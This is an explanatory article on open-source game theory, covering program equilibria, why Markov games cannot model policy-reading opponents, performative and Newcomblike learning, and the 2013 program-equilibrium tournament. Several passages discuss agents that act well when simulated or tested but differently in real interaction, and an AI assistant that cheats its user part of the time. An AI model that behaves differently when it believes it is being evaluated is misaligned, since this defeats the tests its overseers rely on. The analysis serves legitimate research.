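# Environments where agents can read or simulate each other's policies before acting

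## Games in which players see each other's decision rules

Open-source game theory studies strategic interactions in which a player can examine another player's decision rule before either acts. The rule may be a computer program, the weights of a neural network, a company's bylaws or a written statement of strategy. Researchers who work on learning agents call such a rule a policy. In ordinary games, and in most environments where researchers train and test artificial agents, a player sees only what the others do and must guess the policy behind it. Theorists have considered games with visible policies since at least the 1980s. Most later work builds on the formulation in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Tennenholtz had in mind software that acts for its users on the Internet, such as the automatic bidders in eBay auctions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative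 and uncooperative institution designs* and apply it to human institutions as well as software.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden policies

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose, just once, whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs, shown below with the row player's payoff first.

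| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Uncertainty about the other player doesn't change this. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, which is always positive.

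A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1, although each would receive 3 if both cooperated. Current language models mostly play as the theory predicts. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the one-shot game without telling them anything about the other player. Eight defected essentially every time, while the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

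The argument for defection treats *p* as a fixed number, which is reasonable when neither player can learn about the other's policy before acting. Suppose instead that the other player can read the policy it faces, and cooperates with probability *q* if that policy will cooperate and probability *r* if it will defect. Cooperating then earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns 1 + 4*r*. If the other player reads perfectly and cooperates only with cooperators (*q* = 1, *r* = 0), cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If it errs a tenth of the time in each direction, cooperating still earns more, by 2.7 to 1.4. At *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, both earn 1.8. If *q* and *r* are equal, defecting always earns more, as in the original argument. A player that is equally likely to cooperate with everyone therefore gives a self-interested opponent no reason to cooperate. To provide a reason, it must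 treat cooperators better than defectors, which requires some way of telling them apart in advance.

### Submitting a policy instead of choosing an action

A policy can influence those who read it only if someone has already chosen it, so the literature separates the agent that acts from its principal, the person or body that chooses which policy to submit and receives the payoff. The underlying game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, is called the base game. Critch and colleagues describe the agents as playing the base game and their designers as playing a higher-level game in which each move is the choice of an agent.

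When the policies are programs, the higher-level game is called a program game, or open-source game. Each principal submits a program that takes the other program's text as input and outputs an action in the base game. If the principals submit programs *A* and *B*, the first program's action is *A*(*B*), the output of *A* on input *B*, and the second's is *B*(*A*). The first principal's payoff is *u*₁(*A*(*B*), *B*(*A*)), where *u*₁ is its payoff in the table above. The actions are still simultaneous, because each program receives the other's text but not its action.

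A program may run forever, so the game has to handle that case. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a small programming language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) instead allows a default, such as treating a program that never halts as having defected. It also lets each program read its own source code, though this is only a convenience, because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

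Two simple programs from Critch and colleagues illustrate the definition. Both ignore their input; CooperateBot always returns "cooperate" and DefectBot always returns "defect". When they play each other, CooperateBot earns 0 and DefectBot earns 5. If principals could submit only these two programs, the program game would be equivalent to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game changes once programs use what they read, as in Tennenholtz's first example, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

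A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that no principal gains by replacing only its own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the base game has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, the constant programs that play it form a program equilibrium. Access to source code adds equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because two DefectBots are still in equilibrium when each can read the other.

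The payoffs that players can reach in program equilibrium depend on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can to whatever they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect and the best reply to that earns 1. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax payoff, and feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, produces them. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs reachable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games.

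Mutual cooperation, at 3 each, qualifies. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only half the time, which gives them 1.5 and 4 respectively. The theorem does not favour fair outcomes or predict which equilibrium the principals will reach.

### Forms of access

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, uses the term mutual transparency for the condition in which agents have some insight into each other's inner workings. Programs that read each other's code are the purest case. This insight comes in several forms, which leave the agent with very different amounts of work to do.

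Full source code gives complete information about a policy, but *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that a program receiving its opponent's code must still make every inference from it, including whether the opponent ever cooperates. This is harder with neural networks. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that a network's weights are a huge, unstructured list of numbers, and that different lists can encode the same behaviour, so they prefer policies written as human-readable code. Size is also a problem when two networks take each other as input, because at least one must accept an input with as many parameters as it has itself, and most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

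An agent that can simulate another runs the other's policy and observes what it does, without needing to understand the policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, recommend this for opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other and must give up some payoff to do so. They assume that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from the real game, or at least cannot react to the difference. Without that assumption, an agent could behave well in the simulation and badly in the real game.

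**Knowledge of another agent's parameters and learning rule** matters when agents are still in training. A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other agent's parameters as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the learner knows the other agent's current parameters and assumes that the other agent will take one naive learning step. It can then predict the other agent's next policy, calculate how changing its own policy would alter that step, and steer it.

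**A similarity score** summarizes in one number how alike two players are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), principals submit policies, and each policy observes only a measure of how much the two differ before it chooses an action. A principal that submits a less cooperative policy changes the measure, and therefore the other side's response. Kundu and colleagues instead tell a language model that it is, for example, 80% similar to its co-player. In their basic experiment, this number stays the same whatever the model decides. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a number gives a self-interested agent any reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists think an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, while causal decision theorists think it should ignore a correlation it cannot influence.

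The most recent form is **a description in prose**. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies as short documents in ordinary language. In each round one player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient. Glass argues that prose is closer than code to what anyone knows about a person or an organisation, which is the summary of an investigation rather than source code. A prose strategy also still works when paraphrased, whereas a check for identical code fails if someone renames a variable, but the language model can misread the prose.

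Duclaux and colleagues place full and partial transparency on a single scale. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, it provides no information, and the principals are back in the base game. If it always assigns probability 1 to the true program, the result is the ordinary program game. Intermediate cases include putting test questions to a deployed model whose weights are secret, or knowing only that two agents belong to the same model family.

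They also prove that partial access is worthless if each player can swap its program for one that behaves however the player chooses but looks exactly the same to the opponent. The outcomes of (non-random) program equilibria are then just the (non-random) Nash equilibria of the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An opponent might see a thousand answers to test questions and still learn nothing useful if the agent can recognise the real interaction and act differently there. In the terms used earlier, the reader's *q* and *r* are equal again.

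### Seeing a policy and inferring it from past play

An agent that can't read or simulate the other players' policies may still learn about them by watching them play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players meet repeatedly, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves and so encourage it to cooperate later. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Self-interested players can therefore cooperate without access to each other's policies, but this kind of cooperation needs later rounds in which to reward and punish, so it isn't possible in a one-shot game.

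Machine-learning researchers use a more elaborate form of watching called opponent modelling, in which an agent estimates the other agents' policies from the history of their interaction. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. The other agents keep learning, so the history comes from policies they no longer follow. The agents are also modelling each other, so agent A must estimate what agent B believes about A, what B thinks A believes, and so on without a natural stopping point.

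A history of play shows only what a policy did in the situations that arose, and many policies fit the same history. An agent that has cooperated for ten rounds may be following tit-for-tat or a program that defects in round eleven. Source code also specifies the response to moves that nobody has made yet, so a reader who can work out what the code does can identify a defector before the first move. A player that relies on history identifies one only after losing to it. Foerster and colleagues also test a version of their learner that has to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behaviour, and that version belongs with opponent modelling. The Markov game, the standard formal model of multi-agent learning, allows this sort of inference, but its rewards depend on states and actions, not on the policies themselves.

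### Two questions about access

Tennenholtz's theorem shows that access of these kinds can lead self-interested agents to cooperate, but not that it will. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which simulation helps but some cheating remains. Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company that might instruct it to steal her savings. Honest management would earn her and the company $25,000 each. Without simulation, she stays away. When she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, a new equilibrium appears in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating persists because Alice would stop paying to check if there were none. The equilibrium in which she stays away also remains. In other games, simulation benefits only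 the simulator when one side's gain is the other's loss, and it leaves both sides worse off when their cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private.

The other question is whether learning agents find the cooperative outcomes that theory allows. Equilibrium analysis takes well-designed policies as given, but most modern agents learn theirs by trial and error, and the early evidence was discouraging. Hutter reports that simple gradient learners always end in mutual defection, even when each can predict the other's play and cooperative policies are available to both. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, policies that start at random and take turns learning the best response to each other also generally end in mutual defection. The arithmetic of *q* and *r* suggests that this happens because a policy that has not yet learnt to treat cooperators and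 defectors differently gives its opponent no reward for cooperating, so the opponent learns to defect. Once the opponent always defects, the policy gains nothing by learning to recognise cooperators.

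## Why a standard Markov game cannot describe them

Researchers usually formalise multi-agent learning as a Markov game, and the common benchmarks implement versions of it. This model cannot represent an opponent that reads another agent's policy. Standard learning algorithms also assume that opponents cannot do this, and they can learn the wrong thing when one does.

### The model and its assumption

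Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought the model into reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards by trial and error. The field's basic model, the Markov decision process, has room for only one learner, so any other agent becomes part of the environment and its behaviour stays fixed. A Markov game gives every agent its own actions and rewards. It consists of:

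- a set of states *S*
- a set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent *i*
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agents take actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ
- a reward function *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) for each agent
- a discount factor *γ*, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by *γ*ᵗ

Agent *i*'s policy π*ᵢ* gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history of play. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted sum of rewards. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with one state in which each agent acts once.

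*T* and *r*ᵢ depend on the state and the joint action, but not on the policies that produced the action. If an agent cooperates in a given state, the transition probabilities and rewards are the same whether its policy always cooperates or does so with probability 1%, provided the other agents' actions are the same. The other agents' policies also take only the state or the history as input, never π*ᵢ*, so agent *i* can influence them only through its actions.

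This second restriction excludes program games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs depend only on the two actions, even when the players read each other's code. But a program that takes its opponent's text as input is not a policy in Littman's sense. Treating such an opponent as part of the environment makes the agent's reward *r*(*s*, *a*, π), which depends on the agent's own policy as well as the state and action.

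In ordinary research, policies influence opponents between games. Littman trained agents on a simplified game of soccer, froze them, and trained a new challenger against each one for a million steps, which let it learn that agent's weaknesses. The agents trained by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, won no games against their challengers. Those trained to do well in the worst case won 35% and 37.5%. A Markov game describes these matches, but not how the challengers' policies came to be fitted to their opponents'.

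### An opponent that copies a probability

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its opponent reads *p* and also cooperates with probability *p*, using its own random draw. As in the earlier calculation, cooperating then earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + 1. Weighting each by how often the agent does it gives the value of the policy:

*V*(*p*) = *p*(3*p*) + (1 − *p*)(4*p* + 1) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

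This rises from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1, so the best policy is to always cooperate. Yet defection has a higher action value than cooperation at every *p*.

| *p* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Value of the policy | True gradient | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | 1.2 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

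The last two columns concern policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why these methods need no model of the environment. The transition probabilities affect which events the learner samples, but they do not contain the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the derivative, and the learner only has to make the actions that earn more reward more likely.

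Here the rewards do contain *p*, and the product rule gives two terms:

d*V*/d*p* = [3*p* − (4*p* + 1)] + [3*p* + 4(1 − *p*)] = −(1 + *p*) + (4 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

The usual estimate includes only the first bracket, the difference between the two action values. It omits the second bracket, the effect of the opponent's response, which is always the larger of the two. Collecting more data does not correct this omission. A learner that starts at *p* = 0.9 finds that defecting yields 4.6 and cooperating yields 2.7, so it defects more often. The opponent then cooperates less too, and the learner ends at *p* = 0 with a payoff of 1, although every update looked like an improvement. This failure can occur without a second learner, even when the opponent's policy rewards cooperation throughout.

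*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing terms in general. The full gradient is the classical one plus a term for how the policy changes rewards and another for how it changes transitions. The copying example has only one state, so the transition term is zero, and the reward term equals 4 − *p*. This work belongs to performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced that framework for policies that change their environment once deployed. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval rate alters the credit scores of later applicants.

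This literature separates two goals. A performatively optimal policy earns the most in the environment that it brings about. A performatively stable policy could not be beaten by any other policy if the environment it brings about stayed fixed. Against the copying opponent, the optimal policy is *p* = 1, worth 3, and the only stable one is *p* = 0, worth 1. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier methods all used repeated retraining to seek stable policies. Basu and colleagues prove that their method comes close to an optimal policy, but they assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. An opponent that reads source code may respond completely differently after a one-character edit. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption and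 obtains guarantees for random mixtures of policies, but it guarantees only stability, which in this example means defection.

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) extends this idea to several agents with performative Markov games, in which transitions and rewards both depend on the agents' joint policy. The same dependence would arise when agents predict each other while both are learning, as in Hutter's experiments.

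### Ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, had already studied what ordinary learners do when rewards depend on the policy. Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose makers let it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so the data may well favour careful driving. But once people know the car is careful, they cut in front of it, and careful driving no longer works as well as it did in the experiment.

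Bell and colleagues call their model a Newcomblike decision process. It is a Markov decision process whose transition and reward functions also take the policy as an input. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. In their version, which has smaller prizes, a player who takes one box with probability *p* earns 10*p* on average from one-boxing and 10*p* + 5 from two-boxing. Two-boxing earns 5 more whatever *p* is, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the player always takes one box. The copying opponent creates the same conflict between the best action and the best policy.

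Their main concept, ratifiability, comes from philosophical decision theory. Let *q*_π(*a* | *s*) be the expected future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* when the agent otherwise follows π and the environment responds to π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest *q*_π. An agent that knows it is following such a policy has no reason to prefer a different action. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

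Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it eventually chooses only the actions it rates highest. If some other action were better under the final policy, the learner would therefore come to rate that action higher and move away from the policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent that uses the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection meets this condition, so such a learner cannot settle on cooperating with an opponent that copies its policy.

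In some other games, a policy can be both optimal and ratifiable. One example is always choosing *a* in a coordination game that gives each player 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ. A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including unconditional cooperation, but only because the learner no longer observes the reward for defecting.

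Some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to randomise evenly. An ε-greedy learner, which takes its top-rated action except when it occasionally explores at random, never randomises evenly and so cannot converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners, which favour better-rated actions more strongly as a "temperature" parameter falls, almost surely fail to converge.

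Bell and colleagues ran experiments to see how often such failures happen. In a version of Death in Damascus with unequal payoffs, the best policy goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Across at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule, softmax learners reached this policy reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. Learners did worse in a rock-paper-scissors game where a win scored 1, a loss scored −10 and the opponent copied the learner's probabilities. None of the five softmax runs or five ε-greedy runs settled, and the ε-greedy learners went through the actions in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner can converge in this game, but they have not proved it. None of the experiments uses a social dilemma, so the case against cooperation depends on the theorem.

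### Agents that score whole policies

An agent can avoid the problem by comparing policies instead of actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty in which an agent may consider a set of possible models without assigning probabilities to them, and then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. Their agent keeps a list of candidate policies, including randomised ones, and computes a value for each before it acts.

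Aryal and colleagues tested an agent on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box, $1 in the transparent box and a predictor of accuracy α. When the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward therefore changes with *p* at a rate of 20α − 11, which is positive when α exceeds 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent behaved optimally, one-boxing above that accuracy and two-boxing below it. They also report optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

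This was a test of planning, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. At each step it passed both its action and its policy to the environment. Because the environment was fully known, the worst-case rule had little effect, and the success seems to come from scoring whole policies. An agent that scored values of *p* in the same way against the copying opponent would compute 1 + 3*p* − *p*² and cooperate, but it would still need some way to discover that the opponent copies.

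### Environments that run the agent's own policy

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents a library of test environments that can simulate the agent. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history of play, but an extended environment also uses the agent itself, so it can respond to what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

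In the Tempting Button environment, a button is present on a random quarter of turns. The agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent's action has no effect on its reward. The environment instead computes whether the agent would push a button if there were one, and deducts 1 if it would or adds 1 if it would not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. After 100,000 steps, four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. Pushing is the better action whenever the button is there, and nothing the learners observe shows that they lose reward on other turns because they would push a button.

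Alexander and colleagues also prove that two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in an extended one. In their example, the environment simulates each agent after a move that neither would ever make, and gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what the agent does next.

The difference in code is small. When creating an extended environment, the user must give it the agent's class, the code that produces fresh copies of the agent. OpenAI Gym, the standard interface for single-agent environments, has no such step. The extended environment keeps a copy of the agent and trains it on an altered history, for example one in which all rewards were zero. This works only if identically trained copies act identically.

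Multi-agent interfaces also have no built-in way for agents to read each other's policies. In PettingZoo, a widely used Python library of multi-agent environments, the parallel interface accepts one action from each agent and returns an observation, a reward, signals that the episode has ended and a dictionary for extra information. A designer could put an opponent's network weights in that dictionary, but would have to pass them to the environment separately, because the interface accepts only actions. In Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's suite for testing how agents treat unfamiliar partners, each agent sees a small image of its surroundings and the agents under test are mixed with pretrained bots. Some of the bots reciprocate, but they respond to behaviour they have observed and cannot inspect the policy behind it.

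The extended environments contain one agent and no self-interested opponent, so they do not test cooperation directly, but one of their results is relevant to it. Alexander and colleagues modified agents to check whether they would really have made the moves in their history and, if not, to repeat a single fixed action from then on. This improved the scores of two standard algorithms in environments that simulate impossible histories. The modified agents always pass the check in real play, so they behave differently in some simulations than in reality. An agent would also need to be able to do this to deceive a partner that simulates it.

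### Restoring the standard form

A Markov game can have any states and actions its designer likes, so some policy-reading environments can be put in the standard form. Bell and colleagues point out that if Newcomb's predictor forecasts the actual action with fixed accuracy, and the player cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, since the reward depends only on the action. Likewise, a standard learner would cooperate with the opponent described earlier that misreads the agent's move a tenth of the time. But the copying opponent reads only the probability, so it cannot respond to an occasional exploratory defection, which earns close to 5. Bell and colleagues think an opponent that reads only probabilities is the more realistic case for AI, because an agent can draw pseudo-random numbers while its source code reveals the probabilities.

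Another way is to treat submitting a policy as the action. The copying example becomes a game with one state, in which the learner picks a number *p* and receives 1 + 3*p* − *p*². Any method that tries different values and keeps the best will find *p* = 1. This is the program game again, with the principals as players, and it describes the original situation without leaving anything out.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) covers a related case, the Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it before choosing a best response. In one example, commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5. The leader's gradient again contains a second term, for the effect of its policy on the follower. But commitment by the leader alone doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the follower's best response is to defect whatever it observes.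 The copying opponent cooperates only because its own principal has committed it to copying.

Treating policies as actions makes learning much harder. A policy that chooses between two actions in just 20 situations has 2²⁰ deterministic versions, over a million, and a neural network has far more. Each trial also gives only one score for the whole policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns more from a trial because it can use the Bellman equation to estimate each state's value from the next reward and the value of the next state. Bell and colleagues show that the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem does not satisfy that equation. The formulation also puts the reading of policies inside the payoff function, so it can show which programs principals should submit, even when they can revise them over several rounds, but not whether an agent would learn to read its opponent or to act on what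 it read.

The remaining option is to include the policy in the observation. If the state includes *p*, the opponent can follow the policy "cooperate with the probability shown", and rewards again depend only on states and actions. However, this does not fix the learner's gradient. The value of *p* in the state has to change whenever the learner updates its policy, but the usual gradient assumes that the starting state does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it omits the same 4 − *p* as before. A learner that sees *p* = 0.9 still compares 2.7 for cooperating with 4.6 for defecting and shifts towards defection.

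A designer can fix this by splitting the game into two steps, in which the agent announces *p* and then plays. If the environment carries out the announced policy, announcing *p* earns 1 + 3*p* − *p*², and standard algorithms can learn to announce 1. If the agent can still choose freely at the second step, it does best to announce 1 and defect, which earns 5, and an opponent that learns this will stop responding to announcements. The definition of a Markov game does not specify which of these two games the agents are playing, so the designer has to guarantee that the agent plays the policy the opponent saw.

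## Programs that compare source code, and the open tournaments

In a program game, the computer runs the same text that it shows to the other program, so a principal can't announce one policy and play another. The earliest cooperative program, which later writers call CliqueBot, relies on this. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

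Howard (1988) was the first to publish the idea, under the name MIRROR, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Just before the paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz later gave general theorems about what players can achieve with programs that read each other.

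### Why two copies are in equilibrium

Suppose both principals submit CliqueBot. Each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so each principal earns 3. If the second principal submits a different program *B*, CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. The second principal then earns 1 if *B* defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. The same reasoning applies to the first principal, so neither gains by switching programs if the other keeps CliqueBot.

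The usual argument for defection fails here because a principal can't switch to defecting without changing its program's text, and the other principal's CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

CliqueBot also has to recognise its own text, which is harder if the game doesn't supply that text as an input. A program can't contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this in 37 lines of BASIC by storing half of the program and using that half twice. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 are data lines that hold the text of those instructions, and the last line marks the end. The program checks that the opponent's instructions match the stored text, then that the opponent's data lines match the same text with the word DATA in front.

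Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each program plays the other nine once. The defectors score 1 in every game, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each defector, for a total of 13. A few defectors entering a large population of MIRRORs would therefore do badly and die out. A single MIRROR among defectors, however, scores the same as they do and gains an advantage only once a second copy appears.

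### The folk theorem and its cost

Tennenholtz extends the same idea to prove that program equilibria can reach every feasible and individually rational payoff. For any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, every principal submits the same program. The program contains each player's part in that outcome and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to its minimax payoff. It can also look up which player it is acting for, so identical programs can produce different actions.

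The program compares every other player's text with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, it helps punish that player, who then gets no more than its minimax payoff. The chosen outcome gives each player at least that much, so no player gains by deviating.

This also works for the earlier uneven outcome, in which one player always cooperates and gets 1.5 while the other cooperates half the time and gets 4. If the first principal submits any other program, the second principal's program defects, and the first principal gets at most 1. No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a principal less than 1, because either principal can guarantee itself at least that much by submitting DefectBot.

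Fortnow (2008) extended the theorem from Tennenholtz's loop-free programs to general computation, with payoffs that shrink the longer a program runs. Fortnow's version also covers outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices.

Because the theorem is so general, it supports bad outcomes by the same method as good ones. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that some program equilibria are much worse for everyone than the equilibria of the base game. For example, suppose two players each start with 5 and may harm the other, which reduces the victim's payoff by 3 and the attacker's by 1. In the base game, harming only lowers a player's own payoff, so both refrain and keep 5. But suppose both principals submit a program that harms the other player half the time if the two programs' texts match, and always if they differ. Each then expects 5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 3. A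 principal that submits a peaceful program instead is always harmed and gets 2, so mutual harm is an equilibrium. The threat is credible, even though carrying it out lowers the attacker's own payoff, because a principal can't change its program after submitting it.

### Harmless differences that end cooperation

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Suppose two principals both want to cooperate and both write CliqueBot, but one calls a variable "opponent" and the other calls it "other". Each program finds a different text and defects, so each principal earns 1, as if both had submitted DefectBot. Howard gives a similar example in which the programs differ by a few extra spaces. On this account, the likely result is a population of many types with tiny differences, each cooperating with its own type and defecting against everyone else. Principals who can't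 communicate could cooperate through CliqueBot only if they happened to write exactly the same text.

Howard suggested a partial remedy, in which a program compares only the subroutines that the two programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest of their code can differ. This also answers the objection that two identical programs are a single player with no dilemma to solve. Nakayama proved that a program can recognise a wider class of similar programs, though an opponent must still belong to that class.

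It would be better to compare programs by their behavior than by their source code, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge explain in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (2013). They restrict players to decision trees whose conditions can refer to the other players' choices, which lets programs with different source code cooperate. Even then, checking whether a set of such strategies has any outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A program can instead search for a proof about its particular opponent, or simulate the opponent and stop at random, as in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018).

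### The 2013 tournament

Theorists designed the programs in these results to work with each other. In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, tested what happens when strangers write the programs. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the Lisp programming language. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". Every program played every other program once. If both cooperated, each scored 2 points, and if both defected, each scored 1. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the cooperator scored 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had defected. The entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

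Under these rules, a CliqueBot would have defected in every game because it would never have met a copy of itself. Programs did not play themselves, each person could enter only once, and entrants could not copy each other's code.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries, which scored 29.4 points on average. Each program would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36.

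Glass, whose own tournament of prose strategies is covered later, writes that attempts to analyze the opponent's code failed so thoroughly in 2013 that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. The results post confirms that the top three played this way. Glass's reference list wrongly names Benja Fallenstein as the person who announced the 2013 tournament. *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* credits Mennen, who replied there to correct a detail about "my tournament".

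Glass's explanation is also too simple, because the order of finish depended heavily on luck. Sy's program defected with 80% probability. In the official run it cooperated in only one of its 20 games, and it would cooperate that rarely in about 7% of tournaments. When a reader of the results ran the tournament another 100 times, two programs that did use the opponent's code moved ahead of Sy's.

| Entry | Official score | Average over 100 repeats | Behaviour |
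|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Chose at random with even odds |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Chose at random with even odds |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Ran the opponent's code; defected in every official game |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated only with the programs that always cooperate |
| Three CooperateBots | 24, 26, 28 | About 26 | Always cooperated |

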